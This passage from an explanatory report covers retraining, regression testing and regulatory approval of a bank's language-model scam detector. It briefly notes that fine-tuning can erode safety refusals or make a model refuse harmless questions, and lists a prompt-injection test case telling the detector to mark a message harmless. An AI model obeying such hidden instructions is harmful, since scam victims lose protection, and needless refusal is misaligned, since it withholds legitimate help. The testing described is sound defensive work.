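If forgetting depends on how far retraining moves the model, the bank could estimate it by measuring KL divergence on the new examples, without testing every old ability. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a simple curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in language models.

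Chen and colleagues found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Part of the difference may come from how they combined their results, because typical divergences were more than ten times as large on the arithmetic puzzles as on the other tasks. But the link also failed within a single task. A small Qwen model trained on a larger model's answers diverged three times as far as one trained on its own initial answers (9.2 against 3.0), yet lost less on other tests (11.9 points against 14.0). A small Llama model showed the same reversal.

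Later evidence also favours caution about using divergence to predict forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that more divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although it had only six results for each combination of model and task. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two training methods changed a model by almost exactly the same amount on another measure, yet one preserved 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. Sheng and Lu found that divergence helped predict individual negative flips most on harder mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions, which are closer to flagging scams, the new model's confidence predicted them better.

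The bank can use divergence as an early warning during training and stop a run in which it rises unusually fast, but low divergence isn't evidence that the model has kept its old behaviour.

### Refusals and other safety behaviour

A supplier trains its models to refuse certain requests, and the bank relies on some of those refusals. For example, the bank's model should not tell a caller how to word a message to avoid a fraud alert. Fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the training examples are harmless. Chen and colleagues cite 2024 research by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can compromise safety even when users do not intend it to, and by He, Xia and Henderson, who studied which harmless-looking examples weaken safety. A likely reason is that a firm's training examples almost always show the model helping, so they do not reinforce refusals.

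On-policy training may reduce forgetting. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting with five tests, two of them safety tests, and the average loss across all five was close to zero for most of their reinforcement learning runs. But the score on one test can fall even when the average barely changes, so the bank should measure refusals separately.

Replay can cover refusals too. The bank can collect requests that its model should refuse, have the current version answer them, and add the refusals staff approve to the training data. It should also include harmless questions that sound similar, such as "How do scammers get hold of passcodes?", because training can make a model too cautious. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a preference-tuned model would no longer directly answer a question about the toughest questions in the world. The most important protections should also exist outside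 the weights. The fixed rule that blocks account numbers works the same way however the adapter changes.

### Retraining after a change in scam policy

Suppose the bank adopts the new policy on payments to people the customer has never met. It has 3,000 newly labelled messages and 9,000 older ones, of which 900 concern such payments. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Cover the gap.** Staff add the new policy to the prompt on the day it takes effect, so that the bank doesn't have to wait for a new adapter.
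2. **Relabel the affected examples.** Two members of fraud staff read each of the 900 messages under the new policy. At four minutes each and $60 an hour, this costs $7,200.
3. **Assemble the data.** The training set combines the new messages, the relabelled ones, the 8,100 unaffected old ones, and a few hundred requests that test refusals. The bank holds back a fifth of each group for testing.
4. **Train five candidates.** Four continue from the current adapter, at two learning rates, each with and without Xie and colleagues' distillation penalty. The fifth starts from the base model. The release cost in the earlier example already allows for five runs.
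5. **Interpolate.** Engineers average the best continued candidate with the current adapter, starting at α = 0.1 and raising it in small steps. They stop before accuracy on the relabelled messages starts to fall, even if a higher α would prevent more negative flips elsewhere.
6. **Check for the old policy.** Staff write new messages about payments to strangers, worded unlike anything in the training data. If the continued version still lets many of them through, the bank should choose the one trained from the base model and accept more negative flips.
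7. **Use on-policy training if necessary.** If every candidate loses too much old behaviour, engineers can train on the model's own correct assessments, regenerated before each pass. They should do this after supervised training on the relabelled messages, because a model that still follows the old policy will rarely produce the new verdict by itself.

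## Regression testing a new version

Retraining gives the bank several candidates, and it has to decide whether any should replace the version in service. Regression testing checks that a new version has not lost behaviour the old one had. The bank needs both versions' answers to the same cases, because the average score can rise even when many cases get worse.

### Counting the cases that got worse

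Suppose the bank runs 1,000 test cases through both versions of its scam detector. The old version gets 900 right and the new one gets 920.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The gain of 20 cases is the difference between 50 positive flips (cases that only the new version gets right) and 30 negative flips. Xie et al. and Echterhoff et al. calculate the negative flip rate as a share of all cases, which gives 3.0%. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 3.3%. The two rates are close here only because the old version was usually right. In one of Sheng and Lu's mathematics tests, the old model got 449 of 5,000 questions right, and the new one got 248 of those wrong. The negative flip rate for that test is 55.2% by their definition, but 5.0% as a share of all questions.

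McNemar's test shows whether the gain could be due to chance. It uses only the cases on which the versions disagree, since equally good versions should win about half of those each. With b negative flips and c positive flips, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 50)² / 80 = 5.0

If the two versions were equally good, a value this large would occur only about 2.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.025), so the improvement is probably real. An analyst who treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of cases would get a p-value of about 0.12 and might miss the improvement. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided version of McNemar's test for finding harm. The test calculates how often a fair coin would produce at least b heads in b + c tosses. On about 20,000 questions, it detected a fall in accuracy of only 0.3 points.

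A real improvement in the average score may still not justify a release. Suppose the test set has 200 scams and 800 harmless messages, and many of the harmless ones were chosen because they resemble scams.

| | Old version right | New version right | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 170 | 168 | 12 | 10 |
| Harmless messages | 730 | 752 | 18 | 40 |

In the earlier examples, a missed scam cost $10,000 on average, and a false alarm cost $4 for four minutes of a fraud analyst's time. At those rates, the new version's two extra missed scams cost $20,000, while its 22 fewer false alarms save $88.

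A difference of two scams could easily be chance, so fraud staff should read all 30 negative flips, which would take about two hours. If the 12 newly missed scams have nothing in common, the bank may decide to accept them. If eight of them are calls from scammers posing as the bank's own fraud department, the new version has a specific fault, and the bank should block it despite its better average.

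Staff should also look at cases that both versions get wrong, because the new error can be more harmful than the old one. For example, the old version might have sent a scam message to the wrong team, while the new one ignores it. Echterhoff and colleagues propose a broader flip rate that also counts changes from one wrong answer to another.

### Showing that a new version is not much worse

On the 200 scams alone, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.67, which does not show that the versions are equally good at catching scams. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a result can also be non-significant because the test had too few cases to detect a difference.

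A non-inferiority test deals with this by assuming the new version is unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise. The bank chooses a margin, which is the largest loss it would tolerate. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the versions and passes the new one only if the interval includes no loss as large as the margin. For all 1,000 cases, the interval is a gain of 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the new version passes with any margin. For the scams, it runs from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 3.6, so the new version fails with a margin of 2 points. The change plan that American regulators authorised for Fibresolve, software that analyses lung scans, also relies on a paired test.

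The bank has to set the margin before it sees the results, or staff will be tempted to choose one that the new version passes. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, advise using knowledge of the field to choose a margin small enough that any smaller difference has no practical importance. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points, which is less than the smallest gain it found from moving to a larger model. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points, partly because its data could not establish anything smaller. The bank can instead base the margin on costs. If it sees 100 scams a month, each point of margin allows for about one more missed scam a month, or $10,000.

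A small margin requires many cases. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for paired tests that the bank can adapt. If the versions are in fact equally good, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

7.85 × (share of cases that flip in either direction) / margin²

In the example, 11% of the scams flipped, so the bank would need about 2,200 scams for a margin of 2 points, 960 for 3 points, or 350 for 5 points. At 100 scams a month, collecting 2,200 would take almost two years, and by then many would be out of date. The bank may have to accept a wider margin for scams than for ordinary messages. It can also use a training method that causes fewer flips, since halving the flips halves the number of cases needed.

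These figures assume that the cases are independent, but scam messages often come in campaigns that share a script. Suppose the 200 scams come from 40 campaigns of five messages each, and flips within a campaign have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then three times as large, so the 200 messages provide only as much information as about 67 independent ones. Hong and colleagues provide a method for calculating uncertainty from whole groups of related cases. Allowing for related cases can change conclusions. When Kotawala did this for questions on the same subject, the test could not reliably tell apart six of nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard, up from four.

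A model can pass a non-inferiority test at every release and still slowly get worse. If each of 12 quarterly releases is half a point worse than the last, each may pass a test with a 1-point margin, but the bank's model will be 6 points worse after three years. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug testing. In their simulations, it occurred regularly under simple approval rules, but rules that limited bad approvals across the whole series of updates controlled it and still let most good updates through.

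Feng and colleagues also require more than non-inferiority for an update to be acceptable. The new version can be worse by no more than the margin on any measure, and it must be better on at least one. The bank could apply this test to its catch rate and false alarms, comparing each candidate with a fixed early version as well as the current one. The comparison with the early version should leave out cases where a new policy has changed the right answer.

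### Failures that the bank cannot tolerate

For some behaviour no margin is acceptable. The model that drafts replies alongside the detector must never tell a customer to move savings to a "safe account". Suppose the bank tries to provoke this 300 times and the model never does it. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At 10,000 replies a month, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 100 dangerous replies.

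Generally, zero failures in n trials put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. To get the limit down to 0.1%, the bank needs 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble what customers write and be independent of one another, so 300 rewordings of one question don't count as 300 trials. Testing can't prove that a failure will never happen, which is another reason to block the most dangerous replies with a fixed rule.

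### What the test set should contain

The bank can build its test set in layers, each with its own rule for passing. A random sample of its messages would contain too few scams to be a good test set. With one scam in every 100 messages, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten.

| Layer | Example | Rule for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | Recent messages and confirmed scams | Non-inferior to the current version |
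| Cases for the changed policy | New messages about paying someone the customer has never met | At least 95% correct |
| Cases whose old answer is now wrong | An archived message about paying for a boyfriend's flight, now suspicious | At least 95% correct under the new policy |
| Never-fail cases | A customer asks whether to move savings to a "safe account" | No failures in at least 300 trials |
| Customer subgroups | Messages from older customers or people writing in a second language | Non-inferior in each group, with a wider margin for small ones |
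| Attacks | A message containing a hidden instruction to mark it as harmless | No known attack succeeds |

The percentages are examples, but a gain in one layer cannot make up for a failure in another. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes release gates of this kind, with a separate threshold for each type of risk. In its example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and there must be no security violations. In a small trial with 25 prompts on several Claude models, code for databases and logins stayed stable between versions, while structured output often broke. Running 25 prompts three to five times each gives at most 125 answers, which is too few to show that a format is always right.

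For **cases whose old answer is now wrong**, the bank should compare the new version with a target rather than with the old version, because negative flips don't measure these cases properly. If staff forget to relabel them, every answer that is correct under the new policy will count as a negative flip. If staff do relabel them, the old version's answers count as wrong, so a new version that still follows the old policy causes no negative flips.

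An update can help most customer subgroups and harm one. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two pairs of models on 2,000 questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Llama 3.1 improved on Llama 3 in every subject except physics, and Qwen 3 improved on Qwen 2.5 in every subject except law. A bank can look for similar differences between groups of customers. It can also use paired prompts, which *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends. The messages in each pair are identical except for one detail, such as the customer's age, and a change in the model's verdict shows that the detail affects it.

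**Attacks** should come from people trying to break the system and from past incidents. Zhou suggests turning some successful attacks into permanent tests, and planting invented names and account numbers in the system's documents to see whether anyone can get the model to reveal them.

Testing several layers raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing several features of the messages did. Kübler and colleagues address this with a test that takes the layer with the largest fall relative to its noise and compares that fall with a simulation of how large the worst fall would be if nothing had changed. This works best when an update damages a single layer, while pooling all the cases works better when the damage is spread across several.

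### Models that answer differently each time

Even an unchanged model can cause flips. Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice with randomness switched off, and 1.3% of its scores changed. Using different processors or serving software changed 2.4% to 2.8% of scores. At these rates, the bank would see roughly 13 to 28 flips in its 1,000 cases. The bank could measure its own rate by running the old version through the null test described earlier.

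The total number of flips is also a poor guide to harm. Kübler and colleagues tested two ways of running the model at lower numerical precision. One flipped 8.7% of scores and the other 9.0%, but only the second significantly reduced accuracy. McNemar's test could distinguish the two because it compares the number of negative flips with the number of positive ones.

If the model runs with randomness on, a single answer to each case is weak evidence. Cacioli had each model answer every question ten times and calculated the share of correct answers. For each question, he then divided the change in that share by the error expected from sampling:

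reliable change index = (new share − old share) / standard error of the difference

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. For the two Llama models, this meant a question had to gain or lose at least two correct answers out of ten. Cacioli compared these results with those from the usual method, which takes one answer per question with randomness off. That method missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed. Of the 329 questions it flagged as changed, 25% showed no reliable change.

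Cacioli estimates that three answers per question are enough for most purposes. That is enough to measure performance across a large test set, but too few to clear a case the model must never fail. If the model fails such a case 5% of the time, three answers have only a 14% chance of including a failure. The bank would need about 60 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one.

The bank should test with the same settings it uses in service, run each case several times and average the scores. A majority vote would hide occasional failures, which matter because each customer receives only one answer. The bank also shouldn't count three runs of 1,000 cases as 3,000 cases, because repeated answers to one message don't show how the model handles other messages. McNemar's test needs each case to be scored right or wrong, so it doesn't apply directly to averages. Kübler and colleagues provide a substitute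 that randomly swaps the two versions' average scores on each case and counts how often the swapped scores show a fall at least as large as the real one.

Repeated runs also show which cases the bank could leave out when screening candidate versions. Kübler and colleagues had a model answer 12,032 questions ten times each and removed the 5,604 whose scores never changed. The remaining questions accounted for 86% to 89% of the flips they later found in two modified versions of the model. The bank should still use the full set for the release decision, because the shortened one doesn't measure overall accuracy and might omit never-fail cases.

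### Grading by another model

Software can check the detector's verdicts against staff labels and check whether a draft reply gives the right deposit limit. It can't easily judge whether a reply is clear or answers the customer's question. Many firms use another language model to grade these qualities, but its mistakes can seriously distort a comparison between the old and new versions.

The same 1,000 cases could be draft replies, scored by a grader that accepts 95% of good replies and rejects 90% of bad ones, with independent mistakes on the two versions. The old version's score would fall from 90% to 86.5% and the new version's from 92% to 88.2%, so the gap would hardly change. But the grader's errors would raise the count of negative flips from 30 to about 72 and of positive flips from 50 to about 89. McNemar's statistic would fall from 5.0 to 1.8, and the improvement would no longer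 be significant.

In most of the extra flips, both versions gave good replies, but the grader happened to reject the new version's. If staff read all 72 reported negative flips, they would find about 26 of the 30 real ones. They should also read a sample of replies that the grader accepted from both versions, in case it consistently overlooks the same fault.

To correct the scores, staff grade a random sample of replies themselves and measure how often the grader agrees with them. If it accepts a share s of good replies and wrongly accepts a share f of bad ones, then

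true share of good replies = (measured share − f) / (s − f)

For the old version, this gives (0.865 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.90. The bank should measure s and f separately for each version, because the grader may be biased toward one version's style.

A change in the grader can look like a change in the model. Suppose the supplier updates the grader between releases, and it now accepts only 92% of good replies. The new model version would score 85.4%, about a point below the 86.5% on file for the old version, even though it is really two points better. The bank should therefore grade both versions' replies at the same time, using the same grader snapshot and instructions. It should also keep a few hundred replies that staff have graded and test any new grader on them before relying on it. The bank should store its test cases and past results on its own systems, since a supplier may shut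 down its testing service, as OpenAI decided to do with its Evals platform.

Simpler grading software can fail too. Kübler and colleagues had to drop a mathematics test for one large Llama model because the software could not parse its answers properly and scored it near zero. A compressed version of the same model appeared to lose 39 points of accuracy, but spot checks with different serving software showed a much smaller loss, which suggested a bug. Answers that hit a length limit cause similar errors, and Sheng and Lu excluded them because the grader would have marked them as wrong for being unfinished. Someone should read the answers before the bank rejects a version over a sudden fall in its score.

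### Test sets that wear out

A test set becomes less reliable each time the bank uses it to choose between candidates. Suppose engineers compare 20 candidates that are exactly as good as the current version. With 1,000 cases and flips in 8% of them, each measured difference has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring candidate will, on average, appear about 1.7 points better than the current version by luck alone. Related candidates share some of their errors, which would reduce this effect but not eliminate it.

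Using test failures to guide training has a similar effect. When engineers see that a version misses a certain message, they may add similar messages to the training data. The model then gets better at that case, but the case becomes a weaker guide to how the model will handle new ones. Checking the results repeatedly during a test and stopping as soon as they look good also favours versions that did well by chance. Kotawala found that a test designed to allow continuous checking needs a threshold about twice as high.

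The bank can avoid much of this by keeping two test sets. Engineers use the development set as often as they like. A separate team keeps the release set, runs it only on the final candidate, and reports which layers passed but not the individual cases. If the candidate fails, fraud staff may need to see the cases to find the fault. Those cases should then move to the development set.

Feng and colleagues go further and test every update only on data collected after the developer proposed it. The bank could do this for ordinary messages, but it would have too few confirmed scams. A compromise is to replace perhaps 25% of the release set with recent cases every three months. The bank should test both the old and new versions on the new cases, since scores on different sets aren't comparable. Never-fail cases can stay for years, but the bank needs to keep adding to them because, as Zhou notes,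 fixed sets of attacks become outdated as models and users change.

### Predicting which cases will get worse

Testing finds negative flips only in cases the bank has already labelled. Recognising them in service would be more useful, because the system could then send risky messages to a person or to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested whether this was possible, using five updates to open models. They used two multiple-choice tests (MMLU-Pro, 3,000 questions; GPQA, 448), two mathematics tests (GSM8K, 1,319; MATH, 5,000) and two coding tests (HumanEval, 164 problems; MBPP, 500). The table gives the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong.

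| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

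Average accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. Gemma's new version scored 14.2 points higher on MMLU-Pro but got wrong almost a quarter of the questions the old version had answered correctly. The highest rates of such losses partly reflect lucky guesses. On GPQA, the models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and a new version can easily miss a question that the old one guessed correctly. Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K may be the best comparison for a bank whose model is already accurate. It answered about 91% of the questions correctly, and its successor got 31 of those 1,196 questions wrong.

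Sheng and Lu tried to predict the flips from signals that software can calculate without knowing the right answer. Some signals came from one model, such as its confidence or the gap between its two most probable answers. Others compared the models, such as the divergence between their word probabilities, or how much lower a probability one model assigned to the other's answer. They scored each signal by the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a case that did not flip, where 0.5 is chance. They then checked whether each signal improved on the new model's confidence alone.

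No signal worked best everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and the other predictive signals rarely added much. On MATH, comparing the models clearly helped in three of the five updates. Comparisons helped most often on code, but the same signal could improve predictions for one update and worsen them for another. Combining signals was rarely better than choosing the best one. The old model's confidence predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro but often little better than chance on code, so the flips were not simply the questions that had been hard for the old model.

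These scores cover only cases the old model got right, and a bank wouldn't know which those were in service. When Sheng and Lu included all cases, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. This is probably because the new model is also unsure about many questions the old one got wrong, and sending those back would not help. The scores for some comparisons between models fell less. On HumanEval, for example, one fell only from 0.80 to 0.76 for the update from Qwen 2 to 2.5.

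Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of cases to the old model in three of the comparisons. The table shows the results for the best signal that compared the two models.

| Update and test | Negative flips repaired | Change in accuracy | Flips repaired using confidence instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | −0.3 points | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | None | 15.4% |
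| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | +1.8 points | 0% |

Using the old model also loses some answers that only the new one gets right. In the Qwen trial, doing so repaired 12 negative flips but lost about 16 correct answers. Only the Gemma trial showed a clear gain, of three more problems solved out of 164. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a bank choosing them in advance might do worse.

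The models tested had between 7 and 9 billion weights and answered without reasoning first, so larger models or ones that do reason first may behave differently. A sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, gave less precise results because the old model had so few correct answers to lose. Each model answered every question only once, and Cacioli's results suggest that some of the flips were noise. Computing the signals also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which a bank that rents its model may not have.

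For now, the bank would do better to use these signals to choose which messages staff read first. Sending messages to the old version would require keeping two models in service, and after a policy change the old one would still apply the withdrawn policy.

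## Getting a model change approved in banking and insurance

After a new version passes its regression tests, someone outside the team that built it must approve it before it goes into service. At the hypothetical bank, an independent reviewer must approve every change, and a committee must also approve larger ones. How much they check depends mostly on whether the bank classes the change as material or minor.

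### Change control under the 2011 guidance

Banks built this procedure around guidance that two American supervisors issued in April 2011: the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It dealt with model risk, which is the harm a bank can suffer by relying on a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. A change typically went through five steps:

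1. **Inventory.** The bank lists its models, with the owner, purpose and current version of each, and the owner records the proposed change there. According to Risk.net's *Model Risk* page, which summarises a 2026 study of 44 banks, some inventories hold between 25 and 74 models, while one very large American bank has at least 2,500.
2. **Risk tier.** The bank ranks each model by how much harm it could do. Tier 1, the highest, usually includes the models that forecast loan losses.
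3. **Material or minor.** The owner describes the change and proposes a class for it. SR 11-7 called for validation of material changes but left each bank to define them. Banks commonly treated re-estimating the same equation on newer data as minor, and a new method, input or use as material.
4. **Independent validation.** People who did not build the model check whether its design makes sense and compare its predictions with what happened.
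5. **Sign-off.** A senior manager or committee approves the change, sometimes with limits on its use, and the bank records the decision.

Models came up for review on a schedule as well as when they changed. ProSight (2026), a financial trade association, surveyed model risk staff shortly before the American guidance changed. More than three quarters of institutions reviewed their Tier 1 models every year, and about three quarters fully validated them at least every two years. Forty percent of respondents said their institution would pause a model if a review produced a severe enough finding, and keep it paused until the problem was fixed.

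A scam detector that gets a new adapter every quarter would go through eight versions between full validations two years apart, so most of the control over those versions comes from step 3. The usual convention there, that "the same model on newer data" is a minor change, isn't safe for language models. When a bank re-estimates a credit model with ten coefficients, a reviewer can see how far each one moved and ask why. An adapter may have millions of weights, and a reviewer can't interpret any of them. Xie and colleagues also found that retraining a language model on identical data with a different random seed can change the result on 2% to 4% of test cases from right to wrong.

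### What replaced it in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew SR 11-7. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced it. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get something changed. But it leaves the timing of validation to the bank. SR 11-7 had called for a review of every model at least once a year. Under SR 26-2, the timing depends on factors including the model's purpose and the "frequency and scope of model changes". According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require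 them to validate models every year.

SR 26-2 also allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, for instance because of an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. This passage follows a sentence about a model's first use, and the agencies do not say whether it also covers a new version of an existing model. A bank that urgently needed to update its scam detector could reasonably argue that it does, since a new version of a familiar system is usually less risky than an entirely new one.

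The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They would therefore not criticise a bank just for skipping validation, but the bank could still face consequences if the model failed badly.

The agencies define how material a model is by its purpose and how much business depends on it, but not what makes a change material, so banks still have to decide that themselves.

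### The withdrawn statement on money laundering

The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). In it, they had assured banks that the 2011 principles were flexible enough, including on how to validate updates, for banks to update these models quickly as threats changed. The assurance was useful because compliance staff tended to read SR 11-7 strictly.

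The withdrawal of the 2021 statement probably makes little practical difference. SR 26-2 allows similar freedom with every model it covers, and the 2021 statement never formally applied to fraud detection. But banks have lost a passage they could show a cautious reviewer that named criminals' changing methods as a reason to move fast. "Urgent business need" is the nearest substitute, and a bank can write into its own policy that a new type of scam qualifies.

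### Does SR 26-2 cover a scam detector built on a language model?

Suppose an American bank with more than $30 billion in assets runs the hypothetical bank's scam detector. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this narrower definition among the main changes. A detector that takes in a message and returns, say, a 92% probability of a scam seems to fit the definition.

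However, a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but applies the principles to other AI models. The agencies do not define "generative", which could refer to how a supplier built the base model or to what the finished system does. Whether the principles apply to a system therefore depends on its design.

| Design of the detector | What it produces | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
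|---|---|---|
| An older model such as BERT with a scoring layer | A probability | Yes |
| A generative model whose word-choosing layer the bank has replaced with a scoring layer | A probability | Probably |
| A generative model that answers "scam" or "not scam" | One or two words, though software can read the probability behind them | Unclear |
| A generative model that writes an assessment and then a verdict | Text | Probably not |

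It would be odd to call the second design generative, because it starts from the same weights as the fourth but can no longer write text. The third is the hardest to categorize, because a reviewer could call it a classifier based on its purpose or a text generator based on how it produces its very short output.

Under these distinctions, a bank may move its detector outside SR 26-2 by adopting the on-policy training described earlier, in which the model writes an assessment before its verdict. Yet this change makes the detector harder to test, because reviewers have to consider the written reasoning as well as the verdict.

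The bank should treat the detector as a model in all four cases, because its output determines which customers get a warning before they lose their savings, whichever layer produces the answer. Under the footnote, a bank is still responsible for choosing suitable controls for any tool outside the guidance. A scam detector is also one of the easier language models to validate by traditional methods, since investigators eventually find out whether many of its verdicts were right.

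### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, gave examiners of national banks a separate framework for generative and agentic systems. Following an executive order that autumn, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots. The OCC names fraud detection and customer service among the uses that examiners may review.

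Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes two parts of the framework that bear directly on updates. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again when material changes occur. It may also adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model risk work to how fast a system changes and whether it relies on "third-party or continuously updated models". The second part covers a problem that did not arise under SR 11-7, because a supplier can now change the model between reviews. But a bank can reassess after a supplier's change only if its own monitoring detects the change.

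The OCC suggests ranking uses by what could go wrong, how much the system can do on its own and how closely people watch it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The same reasoning applies to changes. If the hypothetical bank let its existing detector block payments without human review, the change would be much more serious than a routine retrain, even though the weights would stay the same.

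The OCC's framework for examiners sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). But Morrison Foerster advises banks that the framework shows what examiners may consider. State supervisors oversee about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group also published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). A bank would be sensible to prepare its answers, whatever the legal status of the questions.

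### Rules outside American banking

The hypothetical bank is British, so American guidance doesn't apply to it at home. If it uses its own models to calculate how much capital it needs, it comes under SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for model risk, which took effect in May 2024. Their definition of a model is broader than the new American one because it includes systems with qualitative output. Under that definition, both the scam detector and the model that drafts replies are models, which largely resolves the hard case above. The bank has to put both in its inventory, assign each a tier and arrange independent validation.

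Canada's Guideline E-23 also uses a broad definition, which expressly includes AI and machine learning. The country's banking and insurance supervisor published the guideline in September 2025, and it is due to take effect in May 2027. It covers a model's whole life, from design and review to monitoring and retirement. In Singapore, the Monetary Authority proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They list change management among the controls a financial firm should have, in proportion to the risk.

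American insurers answer mainly to the states. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and many states have since issued their own versions. Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for its AI systems that covers testing, retesting "as necessary" and model drift. This again leaves the insurer to decide when a change requires new tests. The rules for pricing are stricter. Many states require insurers to file their rates, often with details of the models behind them, and some must approve the rates before insurers can use them. An insurer could therefore update a model that sorts claims letters without approval, but might have to wait for a regulator before updating one that affects premiums.

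The gap between jurisdictions may widen. Most banks in Risk.net's study expected supervisors to relax their scrutiny of model risk in the United States and tighten it in Europe. An international bank that uses one detector everywhere will probably find it simplest to follow the strictest rules that apply to it.

### What banks do in practice

Banks differ widely in whether they validate language models. Before the guidance changed, only two of the 13 banks that Risk.net canvassed for a feature on its *Risk Management* page, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated them by default. The others, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided whether to validate based on risk. According to Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, most banks had skipped validation for Microsoft's Copilot assistant by classing it as a productivity tool instead of a model.

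That choice of label strongly affects whether a system gets validated. In ProSight's survey, 87% of respondents said their institutions at least sometimes validated AI systems that they classed as models. Among respondents whose bank kept AI in a separate inventory, 42% said the bank never validated those systems. The share of institutions with a separate inventory rose from 14% in 2025 to 59% in 2026. A separate inventory can be a good idea because language models need different tests, but many banks seem to have moved systems into one before deciding who would test them.

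Human review fills much of the gap. In the survey, 71% of respondents used it, making it the most common control on AI, while only 10% tested how often systems made things up. But WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that just one bank in five uses tools to measure whether reviewers catch errors. Measuring this matters for updates because reviewers who trusted the old version may overlook the new one's mistakes.

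A third of banks keep no logs for their generative models, according to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*, and only one lender in the study recorded and reviewed every prompt and output. Without logs, a bank can't run last month's messages through a new version, or show which version sent a customer a message giving the deposit limit as £85,000.

Banks also worry about stopping a model that goes wrong. In the *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) from Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software, 230 American banking professionals each named the part of incident response for which their institution was *least prepared*. About 34% chose procedures for shutting a model down, and 38% chose reporting failures to regulators. The widely reported figure in the title of Crosman (2026), *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*,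 is the sum of the two and exaggerates the problem. The survey doesn't show how many banks have no kill switch, because someone whose bank has one but has never practised using it could also have chosen shutdown procedures.

### Does heavy validation keep worse models in use?

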